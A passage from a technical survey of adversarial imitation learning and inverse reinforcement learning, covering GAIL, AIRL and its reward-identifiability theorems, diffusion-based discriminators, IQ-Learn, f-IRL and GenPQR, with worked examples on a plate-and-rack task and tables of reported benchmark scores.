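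| Method | Divergence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) | h |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + eʰ), the same as −log(1 − D) |
| FAIRL | KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) | −h·eʰ |

Ghasemipour and colleagues used this framework to ask why adversarial methods outperform cloning. Cloning minimises a relative entropy in the same direction as FAIRL does, but it compares only action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. Adversarial methods also match how often the policy and the expert reach each state. If the direction of the relative entropy were the main cause of their success, FAIRL should do as badly as cloning. With four demonstrations on Ant, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607, and the pattern was similar on three other robots. They conclude that matching the states explains most of the advantage.

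They call this evidence conclusive, which is too strong. The average of −h·eʰ under the policy does equal −KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π), but a policy update treats the reward as fixed. Suppose the expert chooses two actions equally often and the policy chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. FAIRL's rewards are then 0.15 for the first action and −0.28 for the second, so an update moves the policy further from the expert. Steady descent on that divergence therefore doesn't explain FAIRL's good scores. However, DAgger, which asks the expert for the right action in the states the learner reaches, performed about as well as the adversarial methods with 32 demonstrations, and this independently supports the conclusion about states.

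If a policy only needs to visit the right states, the target states need not come from an expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a simulated arm to trace a wave on an imaginary cylinder by matching points that a short program generated. In a pushing task, the same approach performed much worse than ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

The *Wasserstein distance* comes from a different restriction on costs, which is that a cost may change by at most one unit per unit of distance between samples. The largest possible difference in average cost between policy and expert is then the smallest average distance the policy's samples would have to move to become the expert's. If the policy always puts the plate exactly 1 centimetre from the expert's position, the Wasserstein distance is 1, and at 10 centimetres it is 10. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1.39 in both cases, because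 it doesn't depend on how far apart the two distributions are when they don't overlap. Discriminator-Actor-Critic borrows a penalty on steep discriminators from Wasserstein networks but keeps the ordinary classification loss.

*Chi-squared* divergences come from penalising squared rewards. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) explains that IQ-Learn averages the squares over the expert's samples alone, while its successor LS-IQ averages them over both the expert's and the policy's samples. Using both is safer because a penalty on the expert's samples alone doesn't restrict rewards in states the expert never visits, so those rewards can fall without limit.

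### Diffusion models as discriminators

Much recent work keeps GAIL's training loop and changes the discriminator. A *diffusion model* learns to generate data by removing noise. During training, the network predicts the random noise that was added to a sample. Its error is usually small on samples that resemble its training data, so a low error could indicate expert-like behaviour.

Training the model on the demonstrations once and then freezing it is risky. As *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) notes, the policy can find states with a low error that look nothing like the expert's. The remedy is to keep training the model on the policy's samples too, as in GAIL. *DiffAIL* (2023) is an early example of this approach, and *SD2AIL* (2025), which adds synthetic demonstrations, defines the discriminator as

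D(s, a) = average of exp(−L) over the noise levels

where L is the squared prediction error. A perfect prediction gives D = 1. But once the policy matches the expert, the best classifier outputs ½. If the error is the same at every noise level, it must then be 0.69 even on the expert's own samples. The network is no longer a good noise remover at that point, and its error no longer indicates how typical a sample is of the expert.

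DRAIL uses a network that predicts noise under two labels, one for the expert and one for the policy. The log-odds are the policy-label error minus the expert-label error. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapts DRAIL to pairs of successive states, so the demonstrations need no recorded actions. According to that paper, DRAIL produced more robust rewards and overfitted the demonstrations less than an ordinary discriminator. This could make training easier, but the log-odds still fall to zero when the policy matches the expert. Both this method and *SD2AIL* use −log(1 − D) as the reward, so the bias towards long episodes remains unless the end of an episode gets its own score.

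DiffAIL's main results come from a single demonstration per task and five training runs. The scores are each policy's best performance during training, which someone without the true reward could not identify. The practical benefit of a diffusion discriminator may therefore be smaller than these scores suggest.

Other recent work aims to reduce practice or add a second source of guidance. Ho and Ermon had suggested starting GAIL from a cloned policy, which can be learned without practice. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) pretrains the reward along with the policy. Otherwise, an untrained discriminator could give a good initial policy misleading rewards. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) combines the discriminator's reward with a term that trains the policy to copy the actions of a more expressive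 teacher model. *FAIL* (2026) brings adversarial imitation back to image generation, applying it to a type of generator related to diffusion models.

Even with these changes, the methods still depend on the demonstrations. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) argues that adversarial methods may copy the expert's behaviour too closely, even in states where it is inappropriate, and that using fewer demonstrations makes this worse. This is a plausible consequence of matching occupancies, because the discriminator penalises any departure from the recorded behaviour, including a sensible response to a moved rack.

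A diffusion model can also produce a reward without a discriminator. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) trains a network that gives each action an energy and generates actions by moving towards lower energy. If the expert follows the maximum-entropy model, the negative energy equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities plus an unknown constant for each state. Unlike GAIL's log-odds, this quantity doesn't depend on a policy in training, so it doesn't vanish when imitation succeeds. It ranks the actions within a state, but the unknown constants prevent comparisons between states.

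## Building a recoverable reward into the discriminator

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) combines two earlier discriminator designs. The discriminator in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) classifies single state-action pairs, as GAIL's does, but keeps the policy's probability as a separate term, as the trajectory-level discriminator of Finn, Christiano and colleagues does. Fu and colleagues also tested the trajectory-level method, which they called GAN-GCL, and believed they were the first to do so.

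### From trajectories to single steps

Let f(s, a) be the learned reward for one step. After the transition probabilities cancel, the trajectory-level discriminator has the log-odds

log [D(τ) / (1 − D(τ))] = Σ [f(s, a) − log π(a | s)] + constant

Small differences add up in this sum. If each step of an expert trajectory contributes 0.1, a trajectory of 100 steps has log-odds of 10, and D is 99.995%. The policy then learns little about which of its steps were wrong. Fu and colleagues found that this kind of discriminator easily overfits, and that estimates over entire trajectories vary too much from sample to sample.

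AIRL keeps a single term of the sum and turns it into a discriminator for one step:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)]

With a contribution of 0.1, D is now 52.5%, so the classification stays difficult. However, this classifier differs from the one that the trajectory discriminator implies for a single step. Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that an exact version would have to account for every time and history at which the step could occur. Kang describes AIRL's formula as a local substitute and justifies it by the updates it produces.

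The policy's update is the easier one to check. Its reward is log D − log(1 − D), and since D/(1 − D) equals exp f/π,

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

Under the policy, the expected sum of this signal over a trajectory is the expected total of f plus the policy's causal entropy. The policy therefore solves an ordinary maximum causal entropy problem with f as the reward. The background section of the AIRL paper gives the signal with the opposite sign, but the algorithm and the proofs use the version above. The corresponding argument for the discriminator's gradient is weaker while the policy still differs from the expert.

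Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy, as in GAIL. The discriminator update adjusts only f, because the policy's probabilities are known. The policy update can use any reinforcement learning method.

Fu and colleagues include policy samples from the previous 20 rounds when they train the discriminator. They had noticed that a reward can lose the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which makes it hard to train a new policy on that reward from scratch. Guided cost learning had the same difficulty with the almonds.

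### The learned function at the optimum

Suppose that the expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and that the policy has learned to do the same. The samples are then indistinguishable, so the best discriminator outputs ½ for both actions. For D to be ½, exp f must equal π, which gives

| Action | Expert and policy | D | f − log π | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | log 0.9 = −0.105 |
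| Rare | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | log 0.1 = −2.303 |

Once the policy matches the expert, the signal that trains it vanishes, as in GAIL, but f alone still ranks the actions. Before then, the best f also contains the log of the ratio of how often the expert visits the state to how often the policy does. Uchibe needed a preliminary classifier to estimate such a term, but in AIRL the term disappears when training succeeds.

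In the maximum causal entropy model, the expert's action probabilities are exp(Q − V), so at the optimum

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This difference is the *soft advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the state's overall value when the agent also gets a bonus for randomness. Kang stresses that it contains no information beyond the expert's action probabilities, which behavioural cloning also estimates. AIRL may estimate it better from few demonstrations, since the policy also trains in states missing from them. But an advantage combines an action's immediate reward with the value of the states that follow, and we can't tell from the expert's choices how much comes from each.

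### Swapping what the actions do

A small version of the plate task shows why this mixture matters. The plate is either on the counter or in the rack. Command 1 puts or leaves it in the rack, and command 2 puts or leaves it on the counter. The reward at each step is 0 if the plate is on the counter and 2.44 if it is in the rack, and the discount factor is 0.9. Solving the soft recursion gives values of 23.03 for the counter and 25.47 for the rack. In both states the expert uses command 1 with probability 0.9, and f has the values in the table above, −0.105 for command 1 and −2.303 for command 2.

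Now suppose the two commands swap effects. A new policy trained on the true reward would use command 2 nine times out of ten. A new policy trained on f would still prefer command 1, so it would repeatedly put the plate on the counter.

With the same entropy bonus as in training, optimizing a frozen soft advantage f reproduces the expert's old policy exactly in every environment. The values of exp f are the expert's action probabilities, so they add up to 1 in every state. In the soft recursion, V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(f + γV(next state)) over the actions, and V = 0 everywhere satisfies this whatever the next states are. The optimal policy is then exp f, so keeping f is no more useful than storing the policy itself. Fu and colleagues call such a reward *entangled* with the dynamics of the environment in which it was learned.

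### Separating the reward from the value

If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, the soft advantage has a recognisable form:

Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the true reward with potential shaping, and the potential is V. Fu and colleagues gave the learned function the same structure:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g and h are separate functions, trained together inside the discriminator. h is meant to capture the shaping and leave the reward in g, so that one can discard h after training. Uchibe's classifier had nearly the same form, with a fixed baseline in place of the improving policy.

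In the plate example, the four possible transitions give four equations:

| Transition | Equation |
|---|---|
| Counter to rack | g(counter) + 0.9h(rack) − h(counter) = −0.105 |
| Counter to counter | g(counter) + 0.9h(counter) − h(counter) = −2.303 |
| Rack to rack | g(rack) + 0.9h(rack) − h(rack) = −0.105 |
| Rack to counter | g(rack) + 0.9h(counter) − h(rack) = −2.303 |

Subtracting the "counter to counter" equation from "counter to rack" leaves 0.9 · (h(rack) − h(counter)) = 2.197, so h is 2.44 higher for the rack. Comparing "counter to rack" with "rack to rack" then shows that g is also 2.44 higher for the rack, which is the true difference in reward. A policy trained on g after the electrician's visit would correctly switch to command 2.

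The four equations determine g and h only up to one constant, because raising h by c everywhere and g by 0.1c still satisfies them all. If h(counter) is 0, for example, g is −2.30 for the counter and 0.14 for the rack, while the true rewards are 0 and 2.44.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the policy can't influence the number of steps. If the arm could end the episode and earn 0 from then on, g would give it a reason to do so whenever the plate was on the counter, but the true reward would not. Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL's loss leaves out the state after an episode ends, so AIRL, unlike Discriminator-Actor-Critic, can't learn a reward for that state.

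### Two theorems and their proofs

More generally, Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward and h equals the soft value, each up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and *decomposable*, and f has reached its optimum. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

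For the proof, let Δ be the error h − V. At the optimum, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) on every possible transition, and rearranging gives

γΔ(s′) = Δ(s) − (g(s) − r(s))

The right side depends only on the current state, so all states that can follow it must have the same Δ. The links extend this equality to all states, so Δ is a constant c, and g − r is the constant (1 − γ)c. In the plate example, the counter and the rack are linked because both can follow the counter.

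Their other main theorem is about transfer, and it applies to any IRL method. If the true and learned rewards depend only on the state, and the learned reward produces the expert's policy in one decomposable environment, then the two rewards differ by a constant. The learned reward therefore also produces the right policy under any other dynamics. The proof is similar. Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy have Q functions that differ only by a function of the state, and substituting this into the soft recursion shows that one reward is a shaped version of the other. Since neither reward depends on the action, the potential must be equal at all the states that can come next, and the links between states in a decomposable environment again make it constant. Gleave and Toyer restate the theorem for deterministic dynamics only, because under random dynamics only the average potential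 over next states has to match across actions.

Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. They argue from an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Returning to S gives a reward of 1 from A and −1 from B. An equivalent reward gives 1 for choosing a, −1 for choosing b, and 0 for returning. If the two actions swap destinations, an agent with the second reward keeps choosing a and gets −1 under the original reward on every round trip.

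The example shows that a reward should not depend on the action, but it doesn't rule out dependence on the next state. Gleave and Toyer prove that adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to a reward leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged under all dynamics, so a state-only reward with this term added is a counterexample to the converse as Fu and colleagues state it. The complete function g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) should therefore, in theory, transfer as well as g alone. In the swapped plate task, it would score "counter to rack" at −0.105 whichever command caused it. The plain version of f fails because its value depends on the command instead of the state that follows.

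### Environments where states are not linked

The simplest environment that fails the condition alternates between two states. Each state has only one successor, so no state can lead to both. Gleave and Toyer give a larger example, in which a robot on a chequered grid must move to a neighbouring cell at every step. Each move takes it to a cell of the other colour, so the links never connect cells of different colours.

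*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows what goes wrong in such cases. If the discount factor is 0.9 and we add 9 to the reward of every white cell and subtract 10 from that of every black one, a move from white to black changes the return by 9 − 0.9 · 10 = 0. Whatever the robot does, a route that starts on white has the same return as before and a route that starts on black has a return 10 lower, so no demonstration can reveal the change. But if the robot later gains the ability to stay where it is, it can stop on any white cell and collect an extra 9 per step. If the demonstrator had also been able to stay in place, all the cells would have been linked and the ambiguity would not have arisen.

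Researchers disagree about how often the condition holds in practice. Fu and colleagues write that all the environments in their experiments meet it. *f-IRL* (2020), which reuses their definitions and theorems for a different algorithm, calls it mild. Gleave and Toyer call it a strong requirement and could not determine whether standard robot simulations or Atari games satisfy it.

Simulated physics may not meet this condition. For example, a simulator might update a puck's velocity first, using the force from its motor, and then move the puck by the new velocity times the length of the step. The current position and velocity then determine the previous position. All the successors of a state share the same previous position, so states with different previous positions are never linked. Adding any function of the previous position to the reward and subtracting γ times the same function of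 the current position would leave the puck's behaviour unchanged. However, this ambiguity is harmless if the new environment moves the puck by the same rule, even with a different motor or a heavier puck, so failing the condition does not always prevent transfer.

Coverage of the transitions also matters. Kang notes that h is undetermined at any state that never follows another. The equation in the proof implies that g is undetermined there too. A robot arm's starting pose could be such a state if the arm never returns to it. The theorem also assumes that f is correct on every possible transition, but twenty demonstrations contain only a small fraction of them.

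### Random dynamics

If a wet plate sometimes slips, the same command can lead to different states, and the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) no longer fits the target. The term h(s′) depends on whether the plate slipped, but the command's advantage does not. A good command and a bad one may also lead to the same state by chance. Their advantages differ, but f must give both transitions the same score. Fu and colleagues suggest viewing f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

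Kang considers a weaker requirement, that f equal the advantage on average over the next states. Even that doesn't guarantee recovery of the reward, because the actions must also differ enough in their effects that only a constant function of the state has the same average under all of them. Cao and colleagues give an extreme example in which the agent has just one action and chance can take it from any state to any other. All the states are linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward because it has no choices. According to Kang, a variant of AIRL from 2024 replaces h(s′) with its average under a learned model of the dynamics. This removes the mismatch with the advantage, but the actions must still differ enough in their effects.

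*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise argues that some decomposable environments still prevent AIRL from recovering the reward. It proposes a different condition, that the transition matrix minus the identity matrix must have a rank exactly one less than the number of states. This condition can't be sufficient by itself, because the environment that alternates between two states satisfies it (this difference has rank 1), yet its rewards are ambiguous in the same way as those of the chequered grid. A single transition matrix also leaves out how the actions differ, which is the information the expert's choices provide.

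The structured form is also limited in practice because it needs the state that actually followed each action. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) describes this as infeasible in many settings where the learner has only recorded data or sees only part of the state, so it builds on the plain version, f(s, a). That version can support imitation, but its f is the entangled advantage.

### Transfer to changed environments

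Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small, randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions. The agent received a reward of 1 for acting in one state and 0 in all others. After they shifted the rewards to a common mean, the reward learned by the state-only version of AIRL matched the true reward, while a version whose g could also depend on the action learned a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on the learned rewards, which they held fixed. Policies trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than a random policy.

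Randomly drawn transition matrices normally make the dynamics stochastic, so this success goes beyond the theorem. Kang's condition helps explain it. In each state, the average potential of the next state must be the same for all four actions, which gives three equations per state and 48 for the whole problem. Only 15 differences between potentials are unknown, so with random transition probabilities, a constant potential is almost certainly the only solution. The test is still easy, because the problem is small enough to use a table of values and to solve the policy's problem exactly at each step.

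The next two experiments used continuous control. In the maze task, a point mass had to reach a goal, and a wall forced it to go around on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the ant task, a four-legged robot learned to run forwards, and for the test the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both tasks, they learned a reward in the original environment, froze it and trained a new policy on it in the changed one. The table gives Fu and colleagues' average scores over five runs.

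| Method | Maze | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL's original policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The state-action reward led the point mass towards its old path, which the wall now blocked, and scored close to GAIL's unchanged policy. One would expect this if a frozen advantage reproduces the old behaviour. That result is exact when the entropy bonus has a weight of 1, as it did in the maze.

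The ant had to find a new way of moving. With the state-only reward, it turned to face the right direction and crawled on its two hind legs. None of the other learned rewards got it to move forwards. Even with the state-only reward, the ant scored only 41% of what it did with the true reward, so the general claim of "optimal or near-optimal behavior" is accurate for the maze but not for the ant.

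GAIL's policy is a weak baseline in both tasks because it wasn't trained in the new environment, while the other methods trained new policies there. The comparison between the two versions of AIRL is fairer because both trained new policies there, and only the state-only version succeeded. A state-only reward isn't enough by itself, since GAN-GCL also used one and failed. GAN-GCL had already learned poorly in the original environments.

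AIRL's g was a linear function of its inputs and its h was a small neural network, while GAIL and GAN-GCL used neural networks for the whole discriminator. A linear reward has few ways to overfit, and it suits a task such as running forwards, where the reward may depend mostly on a single speed. Fu and colleagues did not test how much of the transfer depended on this choice. They also tested transfer on only two tasks, with one change each, which is a narrow basis for general claims.

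### Ordinary imitation and the price of the restriction

Fu and colleagues then compared the methods in unchanged environments, with 50 demonstrations per task. These are again average scores over five runs.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
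| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
| Random actions | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

AIRL with a state-action reward performed about as well as GAIL, better on two tasks and worse on the other two. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence against the view, which they attribute to Ho and Ermon, that learning a reward is an inefficient way to get a policy. The result supports them to the extent that AIRL needed no extra stage of training. But this comparison used the version of AIRL whose reward does not transfer, so it doesn't show that AIRL can learn a transferable reward without losing performance or efficiency.

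With the same number of training samples, GAN-GCL came close to the other methods only on Pendulum, the simplest task. On Swimmer it was barely better than random actions, and on Ant it reached about a third of GAIL's score. GAN-GCL and AIRL both include the policy's probability in the discriminator, so most of the difference between them probably arises because AIRL's discriminator classifies single steps instead of whole trajectories.

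Restricting the reward to states had little effect on Pendulum and Swimmer and a moderate one on Ant. On half-cheetah, it cut the score by about half, from 1,839.8 to 891.9. Fu and colleagues don't explain the drop. One possible cause is a true reward that penalizes effort, which no function of the state alone can represent. Suppose two commands bring the plate to rest in the same slot, but one uses twice the torque. Because the transition is the same, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) gives both commands the same score. If the expert prefers the gentler command, the discriminator can't reach its optimum, and even the imitation gets worse. Guided cost learning avoided this problem with a torque penalty that the engineers fixed in advance.

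Letting g depend on the action makes such preferences expressible but brings back the ambiguity. Kang shows that under deterministic dynamics one can then choose any function h at all and still find a g that fits the expert perfectly:

g(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) − γh(s′) + h(s)

With h = 0, this g is the soft advantage. The discriminator's loss is no lower for the true reward than for this solution, so an engineer who wants to learn the effort penalty from demonstrations needs other information to separate it from the value of the next state.

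## Recovering a reward without an adversarial game

At its optimum, AIRL's plain discriminator contains the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. A classifier trained only on the demonstrations estimates the same quantity without a competing network. Critics of adversarial training build on this observation. Turning log-probabilities into a reward takes further assumptions, such as a reward that depends only on the state, but these don't require a discriminator either. In the maximum causal entropy model, the best policy for a given Q-function has a closed form, π = exp(Q − V), so an algorithm that learns Q doesn't have to search for the policy. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) add in *IQ-Learn* that methods like GAIL and AIRL are hard to use in practice because small implementation details can destabilize training.

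Some of the alternatives still train a policy and sample from it. Others fit everything to recorded data.

### IQ-Learn: one function in place of two

Garg and colleagues start from the same problem as Ho and Ermon, in which one side chooses a reward and the other a policy. For a fixed policy, every reward has exactly one soft Q-function, and one can compute the reward back from it:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (average of V(s′) over the next state s′)

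For a fixed Q, the best policy is exp(Q − V), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a). Substituting both leaves a single function to learn, by maximising

J(Q) = (average of φ(r(s, a)) over the expert's steps) − (1 − γ) · (average of V over starting states)

Here r is the expression above, and φ contains a penalty on the reward. For a squared penalty αr², φ(r) = r − αr². J is concave in Q, so it has one maximum, and gradient ascent replaces the alternating updates of two players. When Q is a neural network, J is not concave in the network's weights.

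In the earlier plate task, command 1 sends the plate to the rack. The command's Q-value is 22.92 when the plate is on the counter and 25.36 when it is in the rack. Subtracting the rack's discounted soft value, 0.9 · 25.47 = 22.92, from each gives the true rewards, 0 on the counter and 2.44 in the rack.

However, other Q-values produce the same policy. Adding a number b(s) to the Q-values of both commands in state s leaves their probabilities unchanged and adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward, which is potential shaping. Without the penalty, J is the same for all these rewards. Along an expert trajectory, the discounted sum of V(s) − γV(s′) reduces to V at the starting state. If the starting states come from the same trajectories, J is therefore the average of Q − V over the expert's steps. This is the average log-probability of the expert's actions, which behavioural cloning maximises. J depends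 on the dynamics only through the penalty, which also selects a reward.

Among the rewards that explain the expert, a weak squared penalty selects the one with the smallest average square over the expert's steps. The table gives this reward for demonstrations that start on the counter. The last column shows how often a new policy trained on each reward would use command 1 if the two commands swapped effects.

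| Reward | Counter, command 1 | Counter, command 2 | Rack, command 1 | Rack, command 2 | Command 1 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 10% |
| Log-probability | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 90% |
| Smallest average square | −0.49 | −1.98 | 0.30 | −1.19 | 69% |

All three rewards make the demonstrated policy optimal in the original task. The penalised reward is only 0.78 higher for the rack than for the counter, and it encodes the rest of the expert's preference as a preference for command 1 itself. After the swap, the new policy would still put the plate on the counter 69% of the time.

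The offline version of IQ-Learn takes all its samples from the demonstrations, while the online version also uses the learner's own interaction with the environment. Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn's policies scored 3 to 7 times as high as those of earlier methods on Atari games, with a third of the environment steps, and also beat earlier methods when learned offline from a single demonstration. They also report a high positive correlation between the learned reward and the true one.

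Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, object that IQ-Learn gives up accuracy in the reward to get a good policy. Its Q-function depends on the dynamics of the training environment, and in practice it doesn't satisfy the soft recursion exactly. This error is worst with continuous actions, where one can't compute V exactly and has to train a separate policy to estimate it. Because the reward is a small difference between two large numbers, a small error in either one can change it substantially. In the plate task, a 5% error in the rack's value alone would shift the reward for command 1 by about 1.1, nearly half the true difference between the rack and the counter.

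### Following the likelihood with a policy in training

Zeng and colleagues keep a separate network for the reward. They choose its parameters θ to maximise the discounted log-probability of the expert's actions under π_θ, the soft-optimal policy for that reward. Because log π = Q − V, each step contributes the derivative ∇r(s, a) + γ∇V(s′) − ∇V(s), with V(s′) averaged over next states. Along an expert trajectory, the ∇V terms cancel except for the one at the start, which equals the discounted total of ∇r that π_θ would collect from there. This leaves

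∇L(θ) = (average discounted total of ∇r over the demonstrations) − (the same average under π_θ)

The result is the gradient of maximum-entropy IRL again, in a form that also holds for random dynamics.

Each round of the algorithm improves the policy by one step under the current reward, samples one trajectory from it, draws one expert trajectory and moves θ along the difference between their reward gradients. For continuous actions, the algorithm replaces the exact policy step with a few steps of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method with an entropy bonus. Guided cost learning used importance weights to correct for a policy that was not yet optimal. Zeng and colleagues instead update the policy faster than the reward, so that the policy stays close to the optimal policy π_θ without weights.

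The method removes only AIRL's classifier. Its samples still come from a policy in training, and each update still raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers that of the policy's trajectories. Without the classifier, Zeng and colleagues can prove that the method reaches an approximately stationary point within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε requires four times as many rounds. A stationary point is guaranteed to be the best solution only if the reward is a weighted sum of features. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the theory to neural-network rewards, but only for sufficiently wide networks.

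The likelihood does not remove the shaping ambiguity. Zeng and colleagues recommend a state-only reward for transfer and a state-action reward for imitation, the same trade-off as in AIRL. They tested the policy and the reward on simulated robots, including by training on the recovered reward in a changed environment. They report better results than the competing IRL and imitation methods in both settings.

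*f-IRL* also samples from a policy in training, but compares only the states that the policy and the expert visit. Its reward r(s) depends on the state alone. Let ρ_E and ρ_θ be the two state distributions, T the number of steps and α the weight of the entropy bonus. For an f-divergence between the distributions, the gradient with respect to the reward's parameters is

(1/αT) · covariance of Σ h(ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s)) and Σ ∇r(s)

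Both sums run over the steps of a trajectory, and the covariance is taken over the policy's trajectories. The decreasing function h depends on the divergence; for KL(ρ_E‖ρ_θ), h(u) = −u.

Suppose a one-step task ends with the plate either in the rack or on the counter, and the expert reaches the rack in 90% of attempts and the policy in 50%. The expert-to-policy probability ratios are 1.8 for the rack and 0.2 for the counter. With α = 1, the derivative with respect to the rack's reward is −0.4, so gradient descent raises that reward. Once the policy also reaches the rack 90% of the time, both ratios are 1 and the covariance is zero, so the reward stays at the value it has reached, unlike GAIL's.

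When f-IRL learns from demonstrations, it still needs a discriminator, retrained in every round, to estimate the ratio, but it doesn't use the discriminator's output as the reward. If someone specifies the desired state distribution directly, a density model of the policy's states can replace the discriminator. The formula gives little guidance while the policy is far from the expert, so the implementation mixes expert trajectories into the covariance, as guided cost learning did with its samples. This biases the gradient until the policy's distribution matches the expert's.

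If the true reward depends only on the state, f-IRL can recover it up to a constant. The proof relies on AIRL's theorem, so it also requires AIRL's conditions. Zeng and colleagues criticise the restriction to state-only rewards and note that f-IRL has no convergence proof for the version that takes single policy steps.

The f-IRL experiments used 1, 4 or 16 expert trajectories on simulated robots. f-IRL outperformed the other methods on most tasks, while AIRL performed poorly even after extensive tuning. The researchers rebuilt AIRL on SAC and restricted every method's reward or discriminator to states. This made the comparison even, but it tested AIRL in a form that had already halved its score on half-cheetah in Fu and colleagues' experiments. A maximum-entropy baseline without a discriminator was also strong, so f-IRL's choice of divergence probably explains only part of its lead over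 the adversarial methods. To test the reward itself, the researchers froze it and trained an SAC policy from scratch. They report that the reward also helped on related tasks and under changed dynamics.

### Classification first, regression afterwards

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates the two problems completely. Its method, GenPQR, first fits the expert's action probabilities with any classifier. Their logarithm is already a reward that explains the behaviour, and every other explanation differs from it by shaping. To select one, the engineer states what the average reward in each state should be under some reference policy μ:

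Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s), summed over actions

The simplest version fixes the reward of one *anchor action*. In economic models, for example, doing nothing often has a known payoff of zero. Given μ and g, the reward follows from a linear equation:

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ · (average of Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from μ)

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (average of Q(s, ·) under μ) + g(s)

This Q is the ordinary value of following μ when the reward at each step is log π − g. One can estimate it from recorded transitions by repeatedly computing the right side with the current Q and fitting a new Q to the result by regression.

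In the plate task, if the engineer sets the reward for command 2 to zero in both states, GenPQR returns 2.20 for command 1 and 0 for command 2, wherever the plate is. These rewards explain the expert's behaviour perfectly, but if the commands swap effects, a new policy based on them will put the plate on the counter nine times out of ten. If the engineer instead supplies the true rewards for command 2, which are 0 on the counter and 2.44 in the rack, the same equations recover the true rewards for command 1. The engineer can't tell from the demonstrations which normalisation is right, and needs outside information, such as a second dataset that records outcomes.

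Comparing policies doesn't require the normalisation if the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, under these conditions, the log-probabilities alone give the correct difference in value between any two policies. An engineer who only wants to compare two controllers in the current kitchen can therefore stop after the classification.

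All samples come from the recorded behaviour, so coverage matters. The expert must sometimes take every action, and the recordings must include the states that μ would lead to. The paper bounds the reward error by

√C · [error in Q + (1 + γ√K/(1 − γ)) · error in log π]

C is the largest ratio of μ's action probabilities to the expert's, and K measures coverage more broadly. Both are at least 1, so with γ = 0.9 the bound multiplies an error in the log-probabilities by ten or more. An anchor action that the expert takes 10% of the time makes C equal to 10. Log-probabilities are hardest to estimate for rare actions, so a nearly deterministic expert is a difficult case for this method.

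The experiments compare the learned rewards with known true ones in a simulated problem with five actions and a continuous state. The table gives results for 1,000 recorded trajectories of ten steps each, averaged over 100 runs.

| Method | Mean squared error | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| GenPQR with behavioural cloning | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR with AIRL's policy | 0.63 | 0.72 |
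| DeepPQR (an earlier anchor-action method) | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| AIRL's own reward | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| Log-probabilities | 3.40 | 0.37 |

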